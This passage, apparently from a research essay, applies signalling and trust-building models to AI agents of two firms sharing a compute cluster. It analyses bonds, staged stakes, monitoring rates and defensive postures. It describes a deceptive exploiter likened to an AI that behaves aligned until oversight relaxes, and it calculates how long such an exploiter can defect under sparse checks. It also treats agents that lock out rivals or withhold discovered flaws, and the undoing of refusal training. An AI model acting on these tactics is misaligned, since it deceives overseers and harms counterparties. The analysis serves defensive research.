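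Számadó and colleagues add that decades of fieldwork have produced no clear evidence that costlier signals are more reliable, and they cite studies of peacocks' trains and deer antlers that failed to support the principle. The earlier *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating. Natural selection differs from deliberate choice, but the argument agrees with the conditions derived from Spence, in which *C*ₛ can be zero as long as *C*ₑ is large enough. An agent that wants to reassure a rival can therefore choose a move that costs it little, provided the same move would cost an impostor enough.

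Helping the recipient can also be a better signal than wasting resources. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) models a party that can help another at some cost before asking for its trust. The helper may benefit when the recipient does well. The motivating case is the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, whose best hunters give away most of their catch and gain trusted partners by doing so. Helping is worthwhile for those who value the recipient and will repay its trust, but not for those who would betray it, and the help has to cost more when the temptation to betray is greater.

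Suppose A's agent spends 17 credits on a favour worth 20 to B. If A's agent values B's gains half as much as its own, it recovers 10, so the favour costs it a net 7, which is less than the 10 that trust is worth to it. An expansionist with no stake in B pays the full 17 for trust that it can exploit for only 16. The favour therefore separates the two, whereas deleting 17 credits would have deterred both. But a security-seeking agent may want peace purely for its own benefit. It would then recover nothing from the favour and be deterred along with the expansionist.

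Barclay and colleagues note that a costly signal can be worthwhile for someone who expects a long cooperative relationship but not for someone planning a quick defection, which gives flat costs another way to separate the types. If peace on the cluster is worth 10 a month for three months, a security-seeker values trust at 30, while an expansionist that strikes in the first month gets 16. Deleting 20 credits would then tell them apart. But if the expansionist also gains 10 from each peaceful month, it can behave for two months and exploit B in the third, for a total of 36, and it will again be willing to delete more credits than the security-seeker. Andrew Kydd's two-round model of trust centers on this temptation to wait.

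### Restraint before a shift in power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) work through all four kinds of cost for a case in which waiting brings very large gains. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They accept that this is speculative and that rivals might fear it anyway. A government that expected the United States to use such an advantage to threaten its survival might start a war to prevent it, so Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would hold back. Their players are states, but the payoffs could describe two AI agents if one expected a large upgrade.

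In the model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and chooses a signal of size *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B attacks, each side loses *c*. If B waits, A acquires an advantage. If A exploits it, B loses more than it would in a war, while A gains *V* if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get zero, apart from the cost of the signal.

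If *c* = 5, *V* = 20 and *m* is a sunk cost, a restrained A would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 25, because B's patience saves it from a loss of 5 and lets it gain 20. This is the problem of the deleted credits with a wider gap, and Patell and Guest prove that it is general. The aggressive type mimics if *m* is less than *V* + *c*, and the restrained type would rather fight than pay if *m* is greater. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A pays them whether or not it exploits its advantage. Neither kind of cost gives B any reason to revise its initial suspicion.

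Tied hands do better because A loses *m* only if it exploits the advantage. When *m* is at least *V* (20 here), even an aggressive A prefers to leave the advantage unused. Both types make and keep the commitment, so B has no reason to attack. Reducible costs work under the same condition, except that A puts up assets in advance and recovers them by showing restraint. B still cannot tell the types apart, because an aggressive A also commits. If it refused, it would provoke a war and lose 5, so it always does better to commit and then show restraint.

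Patell and Guest find one exception. Suppose an aggressive A fears that B will catch up and become a danger if A leaves its advantage unused, and considers this at least as bad as a war now. If the penalty for exploitation is also at least *V* + *c*, which is 25 here, the aggressive type would rather go to war immediately than make a commitment it would have to keep. Only the restrained type then commits, so the commitment reveals its type. This is of little help to State B, which learns that A is aggressive by having to fight it.

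The move reassures only if *m* is large enough, and the change in power makes that harder to achieve, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty has to outweigh what exploitation will be worth after A has become much stronger, and a sum that would hurt A today may be trivial to it by then. Concern for its reputation may also restrain A less. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments can only punish a state that still needs something from them. A's past conduct also becomes a poorer guide to its future conduct, since A behaved well while others could constrain it.

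The bond on the cluster must grow quickly as exploiting B's trust becomes more valuable. Suppose firm A is about to install hardware that would make a lock-out permanent, so that exploiting B's trust is worth 160 to an expansionist instead of 16, while peace is still worth 10 to a security-seeker. With an 80% chance of forfeiture, the bond must rise to about 190. If the cost of holding it rises in proportion, a security-seeker pays 9.5 to keep a peace worth 10, so the bond is still credible but barely worth posting. If the new hardware also lets A's agent take the credits back from the operator, the chance of forfeiture approaches zero and no bond is large enough to be credible.

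Patell and Guest suggest some partial remedies for the same difficulties between states. An aggressor can wait until it gets its deposit back, so they look for an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner keeps using it. They suggest AI chips housed in a country where the United States has little control. American users could run the chips remotely, which would keep the holding cost low, and the host could seize or destroy them. To guard against theft, the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike the host and the victim at once. They also mention historical artefacts as assets that growth would not make less valuable.

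They also consider penalties that need no third party to impose them, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres when it detects that their owner has struck first. A false alarm could do enormous damage, more than a mistaken operator could, and an adversary might try to cause one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. They compare these penalties with what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make exploitation impossible rather than penalise it, and they warn that a state's type may change before the advantage arrives.

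Their conclusion is less bleak than the model alone would suggest, because the model assumes that A will certainly get the advantage, and rivals may doubt this. Suppose B would lose 50 if exploited and 5 in a war, so that it attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance of exploitation. If B sees a 40% chance that A will get the advantage and a 30% chance that A would then abuse it, the combined risk is 12% and B attacks. Lowering the 30% to 25% brings the combined risk down to 10%, and B doesn't attack. A penalty too small to restrain the most aggressive governments might still restrain enough of the others to lower B's estimate that far. This is a reasonable case for combining several weak measures, provided that they aren't all flat costs, which wouldn't change B's estimate.

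### Signals from AI developers

The same distinctions help in judging the assurances that AI companies give about themselves. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposes treating everything a developer visibly does as a possible signal of whether its work will benefit society. This includes publishing ethics principles, scoring well or badly on fairness metrics, consenting to independent audits, and doing things it never meant as messages. Rosenstock holds that a statement of commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements in fact behave better.

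Rosenstock asks how hard each signal is to fake and identifies a dilemma over cost. A developer can send a cheap signal without changing its behaviour, while an expensive one may leave it unable to compete. The biologists' argument offers a way out, at least in principle, because a signal can be cheap for a careful developer and expensive for a careless one. An ethics statement costs both the same, but an audit might cost less for a developer that already keeps good records and tests its systems, since it has less to fix beforehand and less to lose from the findings. Whether real audits have this property is an empirical question, for which Rosenstock provides a framework but no measurements. Rosenstock also warns that once companies know what observers reward, they may learn to produce the signal without the conduct. In the terms used here, *C*ₑ then falls over time, and the signal may no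 longer separate the types.

### Where the payoffs come from

Given a set of payoffs, a signalling model can show which moves an expansionist would copy and rule out plausible-sounding remedies, such as sufficiently painful sacrifices, but these results depend on the payoffs. If exploitation had been worth 8 to the expansionist instead of 16, deleting 9 credits would have separated the types and A's agent would have needed no bond. The model can't determine whether the right figure for a real agent is 8 or 16, or whether that agent gains anything from peace.

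The receiver, B's agent, also needs these figures, because it has to judge how much losing the bond would matter to firm A, and firm A has an interest in exaggerating this. If A can replace the 20 credits for 5, an 80% chance of losing them is an expected loss of only 4, and exploitation pays 11. Spence's employer could correct this kind of mistake because it hired repeatedly, learned how productive each worker was, and adjusted its wages until its beliefs matched the evidence. B's agent may not get repeated chances to learn, and the lock-out could be its first evidence that it misjudged A's payoffs.

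## Models of trust built in small steps

If the two agents first dealt with each other over something smaller, B's agent could learn something about A's payoffs before risking a lock-out. Game theorists have modelled relationships that begin this way, and their models show when a small start reveals a partner's type. Most of these models, however, depend on the exploiter being impatient.

### How large the first step must be

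Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present the model with simple payoffs. Two players, each either a security-seeker or an expansionist, play two rounds without knowing each other's type. In each round, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the second round, a security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, while an expansionist gets 1 and 2. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and the other player defects, and gets 0 if both defect. The first-round payoffs are the same but multiplied by *α*, so when *α* = 0.5, the first round has half the stakes of the second.

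Trust, *t*, is the probability that each player assigns to the other being security-seeking. In a single round, a security-seeker cooperates only if *t* is at least one half. With two rounds, it can make its second-round cooperation depend on the other player's behavior in the first. Passing this test is worth 2 to either type if the other player is security-seeking, because a security-seeker then gets mutual cooperation and an expansionist gets someone to exploit. On average, passing is worth 2*t*.

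The test costs the two types different amounts. Cooperating in the first round always costs an expansionist *α*, because it either loses *α* to a defector or gives up *α* by not exploiting a cooperator. A security-seeker also loses *α* to a defector, but against a cooperator it does better by *α* than if it had defected. If only security-seekers cooperate in the first round, the average cost to a security-seeker is (1 − *t*)*α* − *tα*, or (1 − 2*t*)*α*. The types separate if

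(1 − 2*t*)*α* ≤ 2*t* ≤ *α*.

With trust of one in five, passing the test is worth 0.4. By cooperating in a first round at half stakes, a security-seeker gives up 0.3 and an expansionist gives up 0.5, so only the security-seeker cooperates. If *α* is 0.2, they give up 0.12 and 0.2, so both cooperate. If *α* is 0.8, they give up 0.48 and 0.8, so neither does. The table shows the range of first-round stakes, as a share of the second-round stakes, at which only the security-seeker cooperates for different levels of trust.

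| Trust | Smallest first stake that an expansionist won't copy | Largest first stake that a security-seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 150% |

There is a workable stake at any level of trust above zero. Kydd therefore concluded in his 2005 book, which Yoder and Haynes quote, that genuine security-seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. Acharya and Ramsay's bleak result does not contradict this, because their players could only talk. But at 5% trust the range of workable stakes is so narrow that an agent with a slightly wrong estimate of trust or payoffs would miss it. Two players who expect each other to defect in both rounds also have no reason to cooperate in either, though Kydd set this outcome aside as unrealistic.

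GRIT's first steps are likely to fall below this range, because Osgood wanted them well within the limits of a country's security. Suppose trust between the two agents is one in five, and the five-day schedule is meant to lead to an arrangement in which a lock-out would risk 200 hours of work. In Kydd's model, the first step should then risk between 80 and 133 hours. The schedule's steps risk only one to five hours, which is far too little to deter an expansionist.

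GRIT also ties the size of each step to the response, which may make the responses less informative. In the model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a strongly reciprocal strategy gives hostile partners a good reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. A less reciprocal player learns more but forgoes the short-term cooperation that hostile partners would have offered.

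Small gestures can still be useful. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, found that they can overcome mistrust in a dilemma with many players. They might also calm a frightened opponent, as Osgood hoped, an effect that a model with fixed payoffs does not capture.

### Starting small and raising the stakes

Kydd's model has only two rounds. In a longer relationship, the second step is another test, and an expansionist may pass it to reach the third. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models partners who jointly set the stakes of a long-term relationship and can betray each other as it goes on. If the stakes start small and grow, two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. In the most efficient equilibria, good and bad types separate quickly.

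Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain that Watson's model has one good type of partner and one bad type. A good partner could sustain cooperation if everyone's payoffs were known, whereas a bad one would eventually betray, because the temptation outweighs the value it puts on the future. An expansionist that values the future enough would therefore count as good.

The stakes also have to rise slowly, because a bad partner that expects them to rise fast will wait to betray until they are higher. A slow schedule is hard to keep to. In one of Hua and Watson's illustrations, 38% of partners are good, and the rest gain between 11.5 and 30 times as much from betrayal as from one period of cooperation at the same stakes. All the bad partners betray in the first period, and the stakes then climb until they reach their maximum in period 30. But a partner that cooperates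 in the first period must be good, so the player who sets the stakes will want to jump straight to the maximum. A bad partner that foresees the jump will cooperate in the first period too.

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, therefore looked for an equilibrium that partners would not want to renegotiate, and found that only one passed a strong test of this. In that equilibrium, partners still start small, but the types no longer separate as quickly. Software might resist renegotiation better than people do, since A's agent could fix its schedule in advance and refuse to skip ahead, unless firm A overrode it.

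Biologists have studied a similar strategy called raise-the-stakes. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, a player using this strategy invests very little at first and then invests more if its partner matches it. The strategy succeeded in models where players choose how much to give as well as whether to give. Partners in these models can cheat subtly by giving slightly less than they receive, and a player using raise-the-stakes responds by not investing more. But the strategy responds only to what the partner has already given, so it gives no warning of a partner that matches every increase until the largest one and then defects.

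### The exploiter that waits

A simple calculation shows how patient an exploiter has to be. Cooperating at a stake of *s* pays each partner *s*, while exploiting the other pays 1.6*s* and ends the relationship. Each stake is *g* times the last, and a payoff that comes one step later is worth *d* times the same payoff now. An exploiter that strikes now gets 1.6*s*. If it cooperates now and strikes at the next step, it gets *s* + 1.6*gds*. It does better to wait if

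*gd* > 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375.

Doubling the stakes at each step therefore immediately exposes only those exploiters with *d* below 0.1875, who would rather have 19 now than 100 at the next step. Constant stakes immediately expose those with *d* below 0.375. An exploiter with *d* = 1 loses nothing by waiting, so it would strike immediately only if each stake were less than three-eighths of the previous one. The relationship would then begin with its greatest risk.

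The next table shows a fully patient exploiter facing stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The last two columns give the victim's overall result if it loses the stake when betrayed, and if it loses twice the stake, which is the ratio in the first section's lock-out payoffs.

| Stake at which the exploiter strikes | Exploiter's total | Victim's gains before the betrayal | Victim's result if it loses the stake | Victim's result if it loses twice the stake |
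|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 7 | −1 | −9 |
| 16 | 40.6 | 15 | −1 | −17 |

The exploiter does best by waiting until the last stake to defect, which brings its total to 40.6, compared with 31 if it cooperated to the end. The victim gains 15 over the first four steps, learns nothing from them about the exploiter's type, and then loses 16 or 32.

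Doubling is especially dangerous because each stake is larger than all the earlier ones combined. If the stakes were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, like the exposures in the five-day schedule, the exploiter would still wait for the last one. But the victim would have gained 10 by then and would lose 5 or 10, so at worst it would break even. Slower growth makes the betrayal less damaging, though it doesn't reveal the exploiter any sooner.

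### Patience in software

An AI agent may have little reason to hurry. If its principal discounts money at 10% a year, a gain tomorrow is worth about 99.97% of the same gain today, so *d* is about 0.9997 when steps are a day apart. It is practically 1 when they are a second apart.

The agent might still strike early if it could lose its opportunity before the next step, for instance because its principal retrains it or the other side cancels the arrangement. But it would strike at once only if the chance of this were above 81% at every step with doubling stakes, or above 62.5% with constant stakes, and few useful working relationships carry risks that high.

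Patience also undermines costly investments made before the relationship starts, as it did with the deleted credits. Lie-Panis and Hilbe, in *Cooperation investments*, model people who invest in advance to become better partners, for example by learning a community's language. In their main example, honest partners value a payoff in the next interaction at three-quarters of its present worth, and cheaters value it at one-quarter. Because the cheaters are so impatient, an upfront cost between 0.25 and 1.5 times the benefit of being trusted once deters them but not the honest partners.

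### Limiting the damage without learning the type

If the relationship has no known end and the stakes stop rising, the exploiter's patience begins to help its counterpart. Suppose the stakes rise to 4 and stay there. Striking then yields 6.4 once, while cooperating yields 4 at every step, for a total value of 4/(1 − *d*), or 80 if *d* is 0.95. With that much patience, even an expansionist does better by cooperating. Exploiters with *d* below 0.375 will strike by the time the stakes reach 4, and more patient ones have no reason to strike. Like a bond, the arrangement can restrain an expansionist without revealing its type.

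This changes if both agents know when the relationship will end. If firm B's lease on the cluster expires after ten steps, a fully patient exploiter will strike at the tenth. With stakes of 1, 2 and then eight 4s, the victim has gained 31 by that point and loses 4 or 8, so the cap still protects it. But the relationship may never get that far. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) point out that gradual build-up is not generally possible in equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed. The future of the relationship is worth less after every round, which weakens the reason to raise the stakes.

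The cap must also apply to everything an exploiter could take, including its gain from a lock-out. If *d* is 0.95, permanent cooperation is worth 20 times the stake, so a betrayal that gains the exploiter more than that is worthwhile even in an open-ended relationship.

Small stakes also reduce the gains from cooperation. Two security-seekers who cooperate at stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gain 31 each, whereas five steps at 16 would have gained them 80 each. Kartal and colleagues show that small steps make both sides better off when trust is low, but above a certain level of initial trust, the two sides together may gain more if they can choose only between full trust and none. In the baseline version of their game, a player who offers low trust risks 4 for a gain of 8, and one who offers full trust risks 24 for a gain of 32. If low trust weren't an option, a fairly confident player would offer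 full trust and would usually gain by it.

### When to relax the checks

These calculations assume that the victim notices a betrayal immediately. But on the cluster, B's agent might run its jobs slightly above its agreed share, and A's agent would have to spend time comparing logs to find out. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as doing less of this checking. Their trusting player gives up some of its payoff to check its partner's move in every round until it has seen enough cooperation, which took three rounds in their simulations. After that, it checks only a fraction *p* of the rounds and cooperates in the others. If it catches a defection, it goes back to checking every round and copying its partner's last move.

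Perret and colleagues also include an exploiter that cooperates until the checks become less frequent and then always defects. They compare it to an AI system that appears aligned during training and pursues other goals once its developers stop monitoring it closely. In a long relationship, this exploiter can defect for an average of 1/*p* rounds before a check catches it, where *p* is the chance of a check in each round. In a 50-round game, the average is about 4 rounds if the trusting player checks 25% of the time and about 21 if it checks 4% of the time.

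The lighter schedule saves money when the partner is honest. If a check costs a quarter of what a round of cooperation pays, the schedule saves about 2.5 over the game. If each exploited round costs the victim 1, and the victim stops dealing with an exploiter after catching it, this saving is worth the risk only when the chance of facing an exploiter is below about one in eight.

In the simulations, which also allowed for mistakes, reducing checks from 25% to 4% of rounds increased cooperation in stag hunts but reduced it in prisoner's dilemmas. This suggests that light checking suits security-seekers and is riskier with expansionists. However, everyone in each simulation had the same payoffs, while an agent on the cluster does not know its counterpart's payoffs. Perret and colleagues also fixed the length of the trial period and the rate of checking, so the simulations do not show which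 values would still work against exploiters that adapt to them.

Checking less often also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake. A player that checks less often overlooks most mistakes, whereas one that checks every round retaliates against each mistake it sees, so a single mistake can end cooperation for many rounds. With occasional mistakes, adding the trusting strategy and its exploiter to the population increased cooperation even in stag hunts, where they had made little difference without mistakes.

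A clean record is a poor reason for A's agent to relax its checks, because an exploiter would have built up the same record while it waited. It matters more whether cheating would pay if the checks became less frequent. At constant stakes, each hidden defection gains an exploiter an extra 0.6*s*. If A's agent ends the relationship when it catches one, the exploiter loses future cooperation worth *ds*/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay if

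*p* ≥ 0.6(1 − *d*) / *d*.

A's agent needs to check about one round in 32 if *d* is 0.95, about one in seven if *d* is 0.8, and every round if *d* is 0.375. The formula assumes that B's agent can't predict which rounds A's agent will check. It also assumes that the relationship has no known end and that the stakes stay constant, so A's agent should go back to checking every round before it raises the stakes or lets the arrangement expire. Even constant checking would not protect A's agent from a lock-out, because it would discover the betrayal only after losing access.

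## Defensive postures and whether they can be told from offensive ones

A's agent would have less need for checks if B's agent could not lock it out, or could gain the ability to do so only in plain view. That depends on B's posture, meaning the capabilities and permissions that others can see it has. Scholars of international relations have long debated whether a state can reassure its rivals by its choice of weapons.

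### Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying an opponent's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis divided this variable into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack, and the answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have, and the answer mainly affects crises.

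The other variable is whether the forces that protect a state also enable it to attack. If they don't, a state can make itself safer without threatening anyone. States that seek only security can then recognise each other by the weapons they buy, and they get a warning when a rival starts buying offensive ones. A ban on offensive weapons also becomes an obvious treaty to negotiate.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
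|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Security-seekers arm as aggressors do, and may strike first out of fear | The dilemma is milder, and two sides of similar strength can both be fairly safe |
| Postures differ visibly | Security-seekers can show restraint and get warning of an attack, but the attack may succeed | Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy, and have little chance of success |

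Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right of this table. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, largely because its leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, when in fact trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

His clearest example of a visible difference is the nuclear missile submarine. A missile on land could destroy either a city in retaliation or an enemy missile in a first strike, so its purpose was ambiguous. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not help find enemy submarines. Each side could therefore build as many missile submarines as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

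*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) disputes the view that an advantage for offence is bad for peace. It uses a formal model of two states and historical examples to argue that a greater offensive advantage can sometimes lead to better outcomes.

### What a defensive choice reveals

Charles Glaser extended Jervis's framework to explain how states signal their motives. A state that buys defensive forces when it could have bought offensive ones gives its rivals evidence that it doesn't want their territory, because a state that wanted the territory would be giving up the means to take it.

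This evidence is weaker the more expansionists would make the same choice. Suppose B's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that A's agent is expansionist, and A's agent then gives up its power to change anything on B's machines. If 90% of security-seekers but only 30% of expansionists would do this, B's agent should lower its estimate to 12.5%, which is below the one-in-five limit at which peace became possible in the first section's example. If 80% of expansionists would do it, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

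When defensive and offensive postures look alike, a purchase may carry no information about the buyer's motives. Jervis wrote that states which can't read a rival's motives from its weapons tend to assume the worst. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that this is illogical, because an observer with no new information should keep its old estimate. By this reasoning, B's agent should not have become more suspicious when A's agent reserved the processors, if a security-seeker would have reserved them just as readily. But B's agent still had some reason to take precautions, because a lock-out would hurt A less once it had the processors.

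An offensive posture doesn't prove hostile motives either. Glaser lists four reasons a state that wants only security might buy offensive weapons. Offence may have such an advantage that defence is too expensive. The state may have promised to protect allies, it may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or it may want to deter an attack by threatening to counter-attack. He adds that a security-seeker facing a greedy rival may see expansion as a way to protect itself, in which case its preferences resemble those in a prisoner's dilemma.

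Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, replies that scholars like Glaser underestimate how risky reassurance is, because a security-seeker often has to make itself more vulnerable to demonstrate its motives. Montgomery argues that a defensive advantage does not solve this, because it encourages every state to adopt defensive forces, whatever its motives, and requires a state to make large concessions to reveal anything. On this view, states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive postures differ visibly and neither offence nor defence has the advantage.

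The cluster example shows why. Suppose B's trust is worth 10 to A's agent, which sees a 30% chance that B's agent is expansionist and would exploit any weakness. If administrative access is A's only means of recovering from a lock-out, and losing the cluster would be a loss of 40, then giving up that access means an expected loss of 12. That is more than the trust is worth, so even a security-seeker would keep access. If backups reduce the loss to 10, the expected loss is only 3, and a security-seeker would gain by giving up access. But if both sides' backups were so good that a lock-out barely hurt its victim, an expansionist would also lose little by giving up access. A's agent would then have to make a larger sacrifice, perhaps of the backups themselves, to show that it was not expansionist.

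The problem seems less serious at the defensive end than at the offensive end. Where lock-outs do little harm, B's agent has little to fear and so needs little proof. It needs proof mainly if it expects the balance to change, for example because a better model might learn to destroy backups.

Posture is also only one source of evidence about intentions. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, Glaser (2003) argued that Western Europe and Japan were not arming against the United States, despite its enormous military advantage, because they were confident that it had no hostile intentions toward them. Two AI agents that met on a cluster last week have no comparable history by which to judge each other.

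### Non-offensive defence

In the 1980s, advocates of non-offensive defence, also called non-provocative or defensive defence, wanted states to build forces that could hold their own territory but not easily take anyone else's. Glaser notes that their writings followed the basic approach of offence-defence theory, though apparently without its direct influence. His examples include a 1988 special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and a 1990 book by Anders Boserup and Robert Neild.

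Jervis had already suggested that defensive forces can be recognised because they either can't move far, as with forts, fixed guns and mines, or fight well only at home, as a citizen militia might. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. He thought few weapons were purely offensive or defensive, but that observers could often judge which use was the main one.

The main objection is that a state with purely defensive forces may be unable to end a war it did not start. It can slow an invader but cannot recover what it loses, and an aggressor that expects no counter-attack risks less by attacking. Samuel Huntington's work of the same decade on conventional retaliation in Europe supports this objection, and Glaser cites it on the value of a counter-offensive.

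Defences can also support an attack elsewhere, so what looks defensive in isolation may be part of an offensive plan. Hitler built a line of forts, and the German foreign minister reportedly predicted in 1936 that Central European countries would change their policies once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences to cover its troops.

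The idea still has supporters. The collection *confidence building defense* presents a proposal for Ukraine to protect itself with an "emphatically defensive" military outside any alliance. This is easier to justify when a country mainly needs to survive an attack than when it also has to protect others.

### Six postures for AI agents

An AI agent's posture depends on both its model and the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside two layers of software. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and may require someone to approve them, while the scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services. Firm A can therefore make its agent more or less dangerous by changing this software, without retraining the model.

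The table below applies Jervis's test to six postures. It assumes that the cluster's operator shows each firm the other's permissions on the cluster, but neither firm can see inside the other's own systems.

| Posture | What B's agent can observe | How fast firm A can reverse it | Whether it also serves attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The permissions on A's known accounts, but not whether A has others | In seconds, unless the operator must approve | Partly: reading B's files could help A plan an attack |
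| No credentials for B's systems | The accounts that B has issued, but not credentials that A has stolen | Slowly if B must issue new ones, at once if A kept a copy | No, though A could still get in through a software flaw |
| Rate limits on commands | A's traffic, and the limit itself if the operator enforces it | In seconds if A sets its own limit | No, but one command may be enough for a lock-out |
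| Published permissions | The list, which B must compare with the operator's records | In seconds, perhaps before A updates the list | Not for A, though the list may show B where A is weak |
| Backups | Storage traffic and reserved processors, but not what A has saved | Deleting them takes minutes; rebuilding them may take days | Indirectly: they reduce what A would lose if B retaliated |
| Hardened endpoints (machines with known flaws fixed and unneeded services off) | Some of it by probing from outside, which may itself look like an attack | A can weaken them in minutes, but hardening takes longer | Indirectly: they shelter A while it attacks |

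Backups and hardened endpoints are like forts. They make A safer and, by reducing the harm from a lock-out, give A less reason to strike first out of fear, but B can learn little about A's motives from them. Read-only access and the lack of credentials are closer to an army that can't leave home. Of the six, A's lack of credentials for B's systems is the easiest for B to rely on, because B controls those systems and can cancel any account it finds there.

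A security-seeker may also give up very little by adopting this posture. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a long shift in computer security towards "least privilege", under which each program receives only the permissions its task requires, and "default-deny", which blocks everything not expressly allowed. A careful firm may adopt both to protect itself from its own agent's errors. An expansionist would give up more by adopting them, as the signalling conditions require, unless it had another way to gain access.

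The largest difference from the states Jervis wrote about is how quickly a firm can reverse course. A state that wanted to attack usually had to develop and deploy new weapons first, which took time and was hard to hide. Firm A can restore its agent's permissions between two log entries. The cluster's operator could recreate the warning by delaying new permissions. If B's agent needs ten minutes to copy its work and change its credentials, a one-hour delay is ample, provided that the operator tells B's agent about the request when it arrives.

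That solution needs an operator with authority over both firms. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments where one organisation governs every agent, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A delay is feasible in the cluster because it has shared rules, but on the open internet firm A could only promise to wait.

### The same skill finds and fixes flaws

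A list of permissions doesn't show what an agent can do without permission. If firm A's agent can find a flaw in the cluster's access controls, it may not need administrative access to lock B out. The same ability is useful for defence, because A has to find the flaws in its own systems before it can fix them.

Jervis observed that a state could show it had no plans for a first strike by giving up research into hunting submarines. But without that research, it could not be sure its own submarines were safe. To reassure its rivals, a firm might similarly stop looking for software flaws, but it would then be ignorant of its own weaknesses.

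Suppose both firms use the same scheduling software, and A's agent finds a flaw in it and fixes A's copy within an hour. Until B fixes its own copy, A has a way into B's jobs, whatever A's motives for looking. A's agent can give up this advantage by telling B's agent about the flaw and supplying the fix. A security-seeker loses almost nothing by doing this, while an expansionist loses a weapon, so it looks like a good signal. But B's agent can't tell whether the disclosure is complete. If A's agent finds twenty flaws and reports nineteen, it may look very helpful and still have a way into B's jobs.

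B's agent can protect itself better by searching for flaws too. If it independently finds 90% of the flaws that A's agent finds, only two of the twenty remain secret. But one of those may be enough for an attack, so parity between the two models reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

Better AI can help both attackers and defenders. Reid and colleagues report that agents built on language models have improved rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering, where programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. An attacker can immediately test whether a method of breaking in works, and a defender can test a repair, but testing can't show that the software has no other flaws, and someone must still install the repair on every machine. This suggests that progress helps attackers most where repairs are slow, and may help defenders more where they can search new software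 for flaws before anyone uses it. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage on the cluster could therefore depend as much on how quickly firm B updates its machines as on which firm has the better model.

Postures are also hard to observe. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, is known for hiding inside American infrastructure networks. Patell and Guest mention it as a possible existing way to cut power to military data centres. The victim may not notice such hidden access at all, and until someone uses it, it looks the same whether its owner plans to attack or only to deter.

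### Foreclosure guarantees

If a visible posture reveals too little about hidden abilities, a party could try to remove the dangerous option through what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They describe two forms of guarantee that the United States could give its rivals about its AI systems.

A guarantee about capabilities would ensure that the AI systems could not, for example, design decisive new weapons or carry out devastating cyber-attacks. Developers would probably have to remove such abilities deliberately, since they may emerge as a by-product of general progress. A guarantee about propensities would let the systems keep these abilities but ensure that they never used them, even if their operator asked. On the cluster, firm A would have a model that can't break the access controls under the first guarantee, or one that always refuses to break them under the second.

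Patell and Guest identify four obstacles. The first is steering the systems' behaviour. Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse certain requests, and users have often found ways to get forbidden answers, so a government could honestly try to build a system that never helps with an attack and still fail.

Verification is harder still, because rivals would have to believe both that the AI systems they know about are safe and that no others exist. To check the known systems, they might need information that developers want to keep secret. They would also need to know that nobody had altered a system after the inspection, since anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests. To rule out hidden systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the country. Similarly,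 firm B would have to know every model that firm A can run, including those on firm A's own premises.

A third difficulty is that an AI system that never takes part in an attack may still help to discover a technology that people can use in one. For example, if A's agent writes a tool for testing firm A's defences, someone at the firm can later use it against B. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to cover a great deal of ordinary research, and could block much of the good that the system might do.

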